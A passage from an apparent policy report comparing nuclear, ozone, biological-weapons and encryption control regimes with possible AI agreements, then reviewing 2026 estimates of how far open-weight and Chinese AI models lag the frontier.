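Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then have 550 kg. If inspectors find only 540 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. Inspectors visit more often when the material is closer to being usable in a weapon.

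Inspectors cannot measure nuclear material exactly. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors can reduce that uncertainty with cameras and frequent checks, but they cannot rule out a theft of that size from measurements alone.

Undeclared sites were a bigger weakness. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections at its declared sites, yet ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and faster access. By Robichaud's count, 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary, so the states of most concern can refuse it.

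Material accounting helped inspectors discover in the early 1990s that North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning, but no threat or offer they were willing to make stopped it. The IAEA can only report a violator to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

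An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* describes how sanctions led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's programme. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still finding that Iran complied, and Iran gradually stopped complying as American sanctions returned. An agreement can therefore fail because the party demanding inspections leaves it.

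India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their weapons did not violate it. No country has tested its first nuclear weapon while a member. That may be evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but states that want a bomb also have good reason to stay out or to leave, as North Korea did.

### The nuclear regime in 2026

The treaty now has 191 members, and three review conferences in a row have ended without agreement, the latest on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failure mainly to one sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

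The five recognised nuclear states also worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames their resistance as well as the war with Iran. The treaty remains binding, and members will review it again in 2031. But the UN's disarmament chief told the nuclear states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain even if the nuclear states did not keep theirs, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

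Force can damage inspection, as it has in Iran. The IAEA has not had access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. In September, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November, the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

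The material unaccounted for includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, roughly ten times the 25 kg the IAEA uses as its measure for one bomb. Iran says it will not discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The strikes destroyed much of the programme but left inspectors unable to locate the most dangerous material.

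New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps these weapons. Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, but American officials, partly because they could watch its missiles and bombers by satellite, judged that it stayed at or near the limits. If both countries loaded every missile and bomber fully, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

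The United States and the Soviet Union used to negotiate on nuclear weapons despite their other disputes. Russia has now tied arms talks to American support for Ukraine, and China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The same disputes could derail an AI agreement between the United States and China.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year before. The number of nuclear states has held at nine, but their stockpiles have started to grow.

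### Why most countries went without the bomb

The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to isolate because some governments that joined did not want a bomb anyway. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa ended their weapons efforts before joining in the 1990s, so membership mostly confirmed a decision they had already made.

Security guarantees probably mattered more for West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb but could rely on American protection. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Guarantees explain less about Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, or Latin America, where neighbours used a regional treaty to reassure one another that none was building a bomb.

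Cost did not stop determined governments such as those of Pakistan and North Korea. Export controls made a bomb slower and riskier to build, which gave other governments time to respond and may have deterred undecided ones. Coercion has a similarly mixed record. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret. Robichaud thinks sanctions have worked poorly against the hardest cases and better at deterring other countries.

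He gives perhaps the most weight to the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. The norm's effect is hard to test, because countries that follow it behave the same way as countries that have no interest in the weapons. The treaty probably helped most with countries that were inclined to hold back if their neighbours did. It let them prove their restraint, and it gave exporters and allies an agreed definition of a violation. But without American guarantees, it might not have kept Germany and Japan from building a bomb.

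### How far the nuclear history applies to AI

Robichaud finds some encouragement for AI in this record. Weak rules can become stronger after a shock, as they did after India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. Regulators can concentrate on a scarce input, which for AI is probably computing power. Leaders can also decide against a capability within their reach. But the nuclear rules took three decades to mature, while the number of chips needed for a given AI capability is falling every year.

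Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept the comparison between chips and enriched uranium but think the differences matter more. A power plant can run without bomb-grade fuel, so inspectors can tell most civilian nuclear activity from weapons work, but they could not make the same distinction between AI models. Klyman and Piliero also note that governments build very little AI themselves, citing a count of 51 notable models from firms and two from governments in 2023.

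The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than critics of the comparison with AI suggest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a patient government can get close to a bomb without breaking the rules. The critics' stronger objection is that software can be copied. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, favour controls on chips but note that publishing a trained model has no direct nuclear equivalent, and that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

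Klyman and Piliero would therefore put more effort into limiting how states behave. They cite a 1972 agreement that required American and Soviet warships to avoid dangerous manoeuvres but did not require either navy to give up ships. A similar AI agreement could require governments to give notice of large training runs or dangerous incidents. This would be easier to negotiate than a ceiling on training but would not delay anything by itself.

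Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The United States and China may therefore never feel that they have enough. Negotiators failed in 1946 even with the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as proof of the danger, and AI has produced no comparable demonstration.

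The NPT is also a poor model for the kind of AI treaty that Scher and colleagues want. It required most countries to go without a weapon that many of them did not need, while the superpowers kept theirs. A halt on frontier AI would require the countries leading in AI to stop. The nuclear record on restraining the leading powers is much worse, since the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cold War with about 57,000 warheads. An agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI from everyone else would be closer to the NPT, and perhaps easier to reach.

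### How the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

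A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter, so negotiators did not have to control every refrigerator. The treaty instead limited each country's production and consumption, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Members tightened the limits quickly as the science became clearer and substitutes improved.

| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs in richer countries | Limit in developing countries |
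|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by 1998–99 | Ten years' delay |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | Complete phase-out by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 | No change |

The United States had an unusually strong reason to agree. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers. The agency estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. The country would have gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it did not face the prisoner's dilemma that makes arms control hard.

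Poorer countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol because CFCs were cheaper than their substitutes. China and India declined to sign in 1987. In 1990 richer members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and offered $160 million over three years, or $240 million if China and India took part. Both soon joined. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in support.

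Trade restrictions discouraged countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and by 1993 they had also banned CFC exports to them and imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would lose suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members did not have to act alone and the restrictions were powerful from the start. Outsiders therefore had much less to gain from the members' restraint than they do in Scott Barrett's model.

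Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. Thirteen years passed between the scientific warning and the agreement, and another nine before richer countries had to stop producing CFCs. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the first substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and members agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

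### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 was mainly used in foam, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. But in 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings were unlikely to account for the rise, so someone was probably making new CFC-11.

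Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped locate the source. Researchers combined the stations' measurements with wind records and traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. An environmental group also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese government increased inspections and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

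The violation lasted about six years before anyone reported it publicly, and the stations were too sparse to show where the rest of the increase came from. That delay did limited damage because ozone loss depends on emissions accumulated over decades. Six years of undetected AI training might be enough to develop the capability a treaty was meant to prevent.

### What an AI agreement could borrow from Montreal

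An AI agreement could likewise put most of its controls on the few producers of advanced chips, and members could offer computing power or access to safe models to countries that joined. The protocol also allows members to tighten the cuts for chemicals it already covers without every national parliament ratifying the change. With a similar procedure, governments could revise a compute threshold without needing a new treaty each time.

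The use of substitutes for CFCs would be harder to copy with AI. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, so companies gave up very little. No similar replacement exists for a military or commercial lead in AI, unless developers can make a safer model that performs nearly as well. CFC makers could also profit from the ban by selling the substitutes, but a limit on frontier training would take away the product AI companies most want to sell.

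Making CFCs also leaves evidence in the air that anyone can sample, whereas training a model releases no distinctive gas that scientists abroad could measure. Refusing to sell chips to outsiders might persuade a state with a small AI industry to join, but would be much less likely to persuade China or the United States.

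## How biological weapons and encryption software escaped control

Germs and computer code are harder to track than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, or CFCs, which scientists can measure in the air. A laboratory can regrow germs from a tiny sample, and anyone can copy code at no cost. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, but dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Both efforts still achieved something. As far as anyone knows, only a few states have pursued biological weapons since the ban, and the export rules kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years.

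### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though the work can look the same. Companies make medicines with the same equipment and processes that a weapons programme would use. For that reason, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), some specialists increasingly believe that true verification may be impossible.

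The IAEA's accounting for nuclear material would be little help with biological weapons. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about 280 trillion descendants after a day, if the nutrients last. A government could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a single vial afterwards. Inspectors would have to rely on indirect signs, such as fermenters far larger than a vaccine plant needs.

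The convention does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept this weak arrangement partly because it was giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the treaty was shallow for the United States, but it required much more of the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons.

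### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was building a second generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the work continued into the 1990s, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security. Much of the programme operated under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and also did real medical work.

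In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but outside scientists disagreed about the evidence for years. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

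The other members waited 17 years after the signing for good evidence of a huge violation, and it came from an insider. A large secret AI project would also have many employees who might talk. But an AI agreement would fail if detection took anywhere near that long, and the Sverdlovsk leak shows that even a deadly accident may not settle whether a state is cheating.

Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If that belief was widespread, the lack of inspections did harm by leaving the United States unable to prove that it had stopped, as well as by hiding the Soviet programme. Inspections might have removed that excuse, but they would not have changed the minds of Soviet officials who wanted the weapons regardless.

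### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

After the Cold War, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a verification system. The protocol they began negotiating in 1995 would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

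*Governing dual-use technologies* attributes the American refusal to accept biological weapons inspections to concern about proprietary information. US officials also argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat. Both objections can hold, because inspectors could learn a drug company's secrets at a declared site and still miss a hidden laboratory. Biology is a good example of what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone for arms control.

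But dual use does not always rule out inspection. Ordinary chemical companies also handle ingredients for nerve gas, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate. Scharre and Lamberth report that states had destroyed 99% of their declared stockpiles by 2022. A militarily useful chemical arsenal usually requires tonnes of identifiable compounds, which inspectors can measure. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined the convention.

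Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They are further from a final agreement than they appear, because the group decides by consensus and agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification.

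States also disagree over export controls. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and others that want to keep the right to refuse sales. The nuclear treaty contains a similar bargain.

The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. An agreement would give the convention a scientific advisory body and a mechanism for cooperation, but its main step on verification would be to create another working group. CBW Events reports that the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that the process could implode without agreement.

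In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and Fluegel saw a political opportunity. AI could, for example, search public information for hints of a secret programme, though no expert expected it to solve the problem by itself. But the White House and the State Department published no plan, according to *A very thin gruel indeed*, The Trench's sceptical commentary on the pledge.

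### Why so few states have biological weapons

South Africa had a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the convention, produced biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. In recent years the US State Department has also accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both countries deny. Other programmes may remain undiscovered. The list is still short, given that biotechnology has spread around the world over the past half century.

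CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention a major part of the credit, and Scharre and Lamberth rank it and the chemical weapons ban among the most successful weapons bans. The treaty gave governments a clear rule and a reason to reject programmes proposed by officers or scientists. Governments that cheated had to do so in secret, which makes it harder to train troops with a weapon or threaten an enemy with it.

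Most governments may never have wanted biological weapons much. Germs take days to work, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. States with nuclear weapons already had a more reliable way to deter attack. The taboo against poison is also thousands of years older than the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Geneva Protocol had banned the use of biological weapons in war since 1925.

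There are too few cases to separate the effect of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention from that of governments' low interest in the weapons. But the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet government, which valued them. A similar ban on AI could reinforce the restraint of governments with little interest in a particular military use, but it would be much weaker against a government that expected AI to decide a war.

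### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a long number, and an eavesdropper can try to find it by testing every possibility. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would get through all 40-bit keys in 18 minutes and all 56-bit keys in a little over two years. For 128-bit keys, it would need about 10^22 years.

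Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government business. Then banks and other companies began to need it, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over an open line. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how the NSA tried to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research and told an engineering society that a symposium on the subject would violate arms export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the NSA began talking to academics openly in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited role for security reviews of research. Vermeer thinks the controls had some success while researchers and companies accepted the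 reasons for them.

That acceptance faded as commerce moved online. American law classed encryption products as munitions, and companies could not freely export strong ones without meeting conditions such as keeping a spare key for the authorities. For much of the 1990s, exported mass-market software was in practice limited to 40-bit keys. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave foreigners a 40-bit version.

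Like a compute threshold, a limit on key length is attractive because anyone can check it. But the limits on encryption went out of date quickly. In 1998 a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days. Faster computers made the permitted encryption too weak to be useful. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because better algorithms make the permitted AI models more capable.

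### A book that the law let through

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Others put it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal investigators examined for three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charges, and by then nobody could have recalled the copies.

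The export rules covered software but not printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and legally rebuilt the program from it.

Several Americans challenged the rules in court. The State Department had allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export a textbook containing encryption code but refused permission for a disk with the same code, and a judge upheld that refusal in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a mathematics student, won a ruling from a panel of appeals judges in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. The law professor Peter Junger also sued, and in April 2000 another appeals court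 agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the controls were legal.

So no court permanently struck down the controls. Vermeer lists these cases and new legislation among the reasons the controls became harder to enforce. An American law against publishing AI models would probably face similar lawsuits. Judges might treat model weights differently from source code, because people cannot read billions of numbers the way they read a program.

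### Foreign suppliers and the relaxation of 2000

American restrictions would have done more if other producers had matched them. Governments tried to coordinate mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996 to restrict exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology. In 1998 its members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But the arrangement is not legally binding, and each government decides which exports to license. Public-domain software was exempt, and Israel, which had a strong encryption industry, was not a member. Scharre and Lamberth compare such arrangements to cartels, which can at best slow the spread of a technology.

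*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999), a survey by researchers at George Washington University, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than a survey had found 18 months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. Customers who could not buy a strong American product therefore had many foreign alternatives.

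The survey does not prove that the controls created this industry, because the internet was increasing demand everywhere and foreign researchers had their own expertise. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* cites strong ciphers developed abroad, such as IDEA and GOST. The institute was campaigning against the controls, but it was right about those ciphers. The controls probably still helped foreign firms, and Vermeer cites some evidence that American software companies lost significant business to these firms.

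GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* found a worldwide trend towards relaxing restrictions on encryption and few countries with strong limits on domestic use. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time review. Anyone who published source code freely online only had to notify the government.

The encryption market was still international in 2016, when *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) counted 865 products from 55 countries and found that two-thirds of the suppliers were outside the United States. The total includes American products, so it does not show how much the foreign industry had grown since 1999.

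### What the controls delayed

Throughout the 1990s, anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it, and the people the NSA most wanted to monitor were probably among the most determined. The controls instead delayed its arrival in browsers, office software and other products that people used without thinking about encryption. Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world.

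That delay may have helped the NSA by letting it read more ordinary traffic for longer, though outsiders cannot measure the benefit. The rules also slowed the adoption of encryption inside the United States, which made American computers less secure. Engineers built the weak "export-grade" option into technical standards, where it remained after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it, and Vermeer links the same practice to weaknesses discovered in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

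Encryption is a difficult case for the assumption that delay is valuable, because it is itself a defence and delaying its spread left people less prepared. AI that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, so a regime that kept it from everyone could repeat the mistake of leaving people less prepared.

### The four histories compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Biological weapons | Encryption software |
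|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical bottleneck** | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Chemical plants | Very little that is specific to weapons | None |
| **Ease of copying** | Low: designs are copyable, but the material is not | Low: needs a factory | High: germs regrow from a small sample | Very high: free and instant |
| **Civilian value** | Substantial, but power plants do not need bomb-grade fuel | High until substitutes arrived | Very high: medicine and research | Very high: banking, commerce and privacy |
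| **Number of actors** | A few states and exporters | A few main producers | Thousands of laboratories | Hundreds of companies, plus volunteers |
| **Visibility of violations** | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Good, but only after years | Very poor | Copies are easy to find but hard to trace or recall |
| **Time to agreement** | 23 years from the first bomb to the 1968 treaty | 13 years from the first warning to the Montreal Protocol | 4 years from a British proposal to the ban; no agreement on verification 54 years later | 22 years from public-key cryptography to the Wassenaar limits of 1998 |

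Controls lasted longer where they could target a physical bottleneck and a few producers. Agreements reached quickly were not necessarily successful. Governments agreed on the biological weapons ban fastest, largely because they left out inspections, which they still cannot agree on.

Training a frontier AI model is somewhat like producing uranium for a bomb, but the finished weights can spread like PGP. Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style governance might suit dangerous AI that requires large resources and physical assets, and advises caution about copying the encryption controls. On that view, a government should try to act before a model's weights get out.

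Scharre and Lamberth explain the record of arms control with two broad factors, desirability and feasibility. How desirable control is to states depends on whether a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Control is more feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do too, and few states need to take part. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference.

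Their account fits the nuclear and biological cases fairly well. The nuclear powers kept a weapon they considered uniquely valuable, while most states accepted a ban on biological weapons, which were horrible and of doubtful use. Feasibility helps explain why the Soviet Union could cheat on that ban for so long. The account also explains much of the ozone case if the cost of giving up a product replaces military value, but it leaves out the payments and trade restrictions that got reluctant countries to join.

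A larger gap is that the factors that determine desirability do not include civilian demand. American controls on encryption gave way mainly because businesses and citizens wanted the product, and such demand could matter as much as military value for AI. Scharre and Lamberth do recognise that AI's many civilian uses make it hard to contain, and they expect limits on specific military applications to be more realistic than a general ban.

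They also advise governments that regulate a new technology in advance to base the rules on a weapon's intended purpose, because technical details change. The key-length limits support that advice. But the biological convention bases its rule on purpose, which is the hardest thing for inspectors to determine.

It is also difficult to judge a weapon's military value in advance. In 1915 armies hoped poison gas would break the stalemate on the Western Front, and by the Second World War they knew it would not. An explanation based on a weapon's usefulness can therefore look convincing afterwards without having predicted much.

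Four cases cannot show which features matter. Suppose two regimes succeeded and two failed, and that six irrelevant features were each present or absent at random. There would still be about a 55% chance that at least one of them perfectly separated the successes from the failures. The real features also tend to occur together, since a technology that is easy to copy usually has many producers and no bottleneck.

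The choice of cases is another problem. Vermeer selected technologies, including nuclear power and encryption, mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and such famous cases may be unusual. Scharre and Lamberth list dozens of cases, a broader sample, but they rated the outcomes themselves and left out weapons that nobody tried to control.

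## Measurements of how fast AI spreads

Anyone who wants to act before a model's weights get out needs to know how long a capability stays with its first developer. Researchers measure this as a capability lag, the time from when a capability first appears at the frontier to when a given group of others matches it. In 2026, most estimates of the lag for models anyone can download were between four and ten months. Businesses, clinics and road authorities have been slower to adopt AI.

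### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average gap of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

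The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI resampled the test scores many times and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples, which favors the open model. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). By the stricter rule, it was level with the frontier of five months earlier.

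A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons overlap heavily. Their averages differ partly because the Epoch AI comparison here treats models as equal only if their scores are within one point of each other.

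Downloading a model is easier than running it, since the largest models need several data-centre chips. In 2025 Epoch AI looked at which models people could run at home on the best gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The card's memory can hold a model of up to roughly 40 billion parameters if each parameter is compressed to about half a byte. The best models of that size matched the frontier models of 6.3 months earlier on a composite index, 7.4 months earlier on graduate-level science questions and 12.4 months earlier on a ranking based on users' votes.

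Epoch AI thinks the practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Even so, a gaming card has far less computing power than the 16 H100-equivalents above which Scher and colleagues would inspect clusters.

### Why public tests understate the lag

Developers can see the questions in a public test, and may train on them by accident or deliberately collect similar material. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on a Chinese model, many companies buy training data for tests where they lag. This can raise a model's score more than its general ability. Leading American companies also buy such data, but they can learn from many paying customers too and may depend less on published scores.

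Across 17 tests in 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions stay secret. These figures come from measuring the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open model passing the same one. Thresholds are usually set at every 5 percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

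The private figure could be too high because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026. CAISI put the model about eight months behind, using nine tests that included two whose questions developers could not have trained on.

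Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, took first place in a public ranking of web-page coding in July 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics test, far behind the best Western models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

Public comparisons also miss models that companies have built but not released. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI that finds and repairs flaws in software, avoids this by measuring the delay from the first system known to have reached a given level, even if only its developer could use it. Open-weight models reached a competent level at finding and confirming flaws within 10 months, and an expert level within 14 months. Both figures are upper bounds, since an open-weight model may have reached the level before anyone tested it.

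### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Kimi K3 briefly seemed to have erased the American lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* cut its estimate to perhaps 3 to 5 months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimates that the lag is at least 4 months and most likely about 6, and adds that each month of lag now covers more progress than it used to.

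Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. At attacking simulated company networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

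AISI warned that these results do not predict how soon open models will match two closed ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in hacking that April. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gives an early indication. Three months after the April advances, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was still well short of matching them. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

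Later rankings showed Chinese models both losing and gaining ground. Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the leader on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks. The Chinese model scored 81.1 and the leader 83.4. The gap had been about 15% earlier in the year.

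By late November, the gap appeared to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article suggested the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and found it harder to learn from the outputs of American models.

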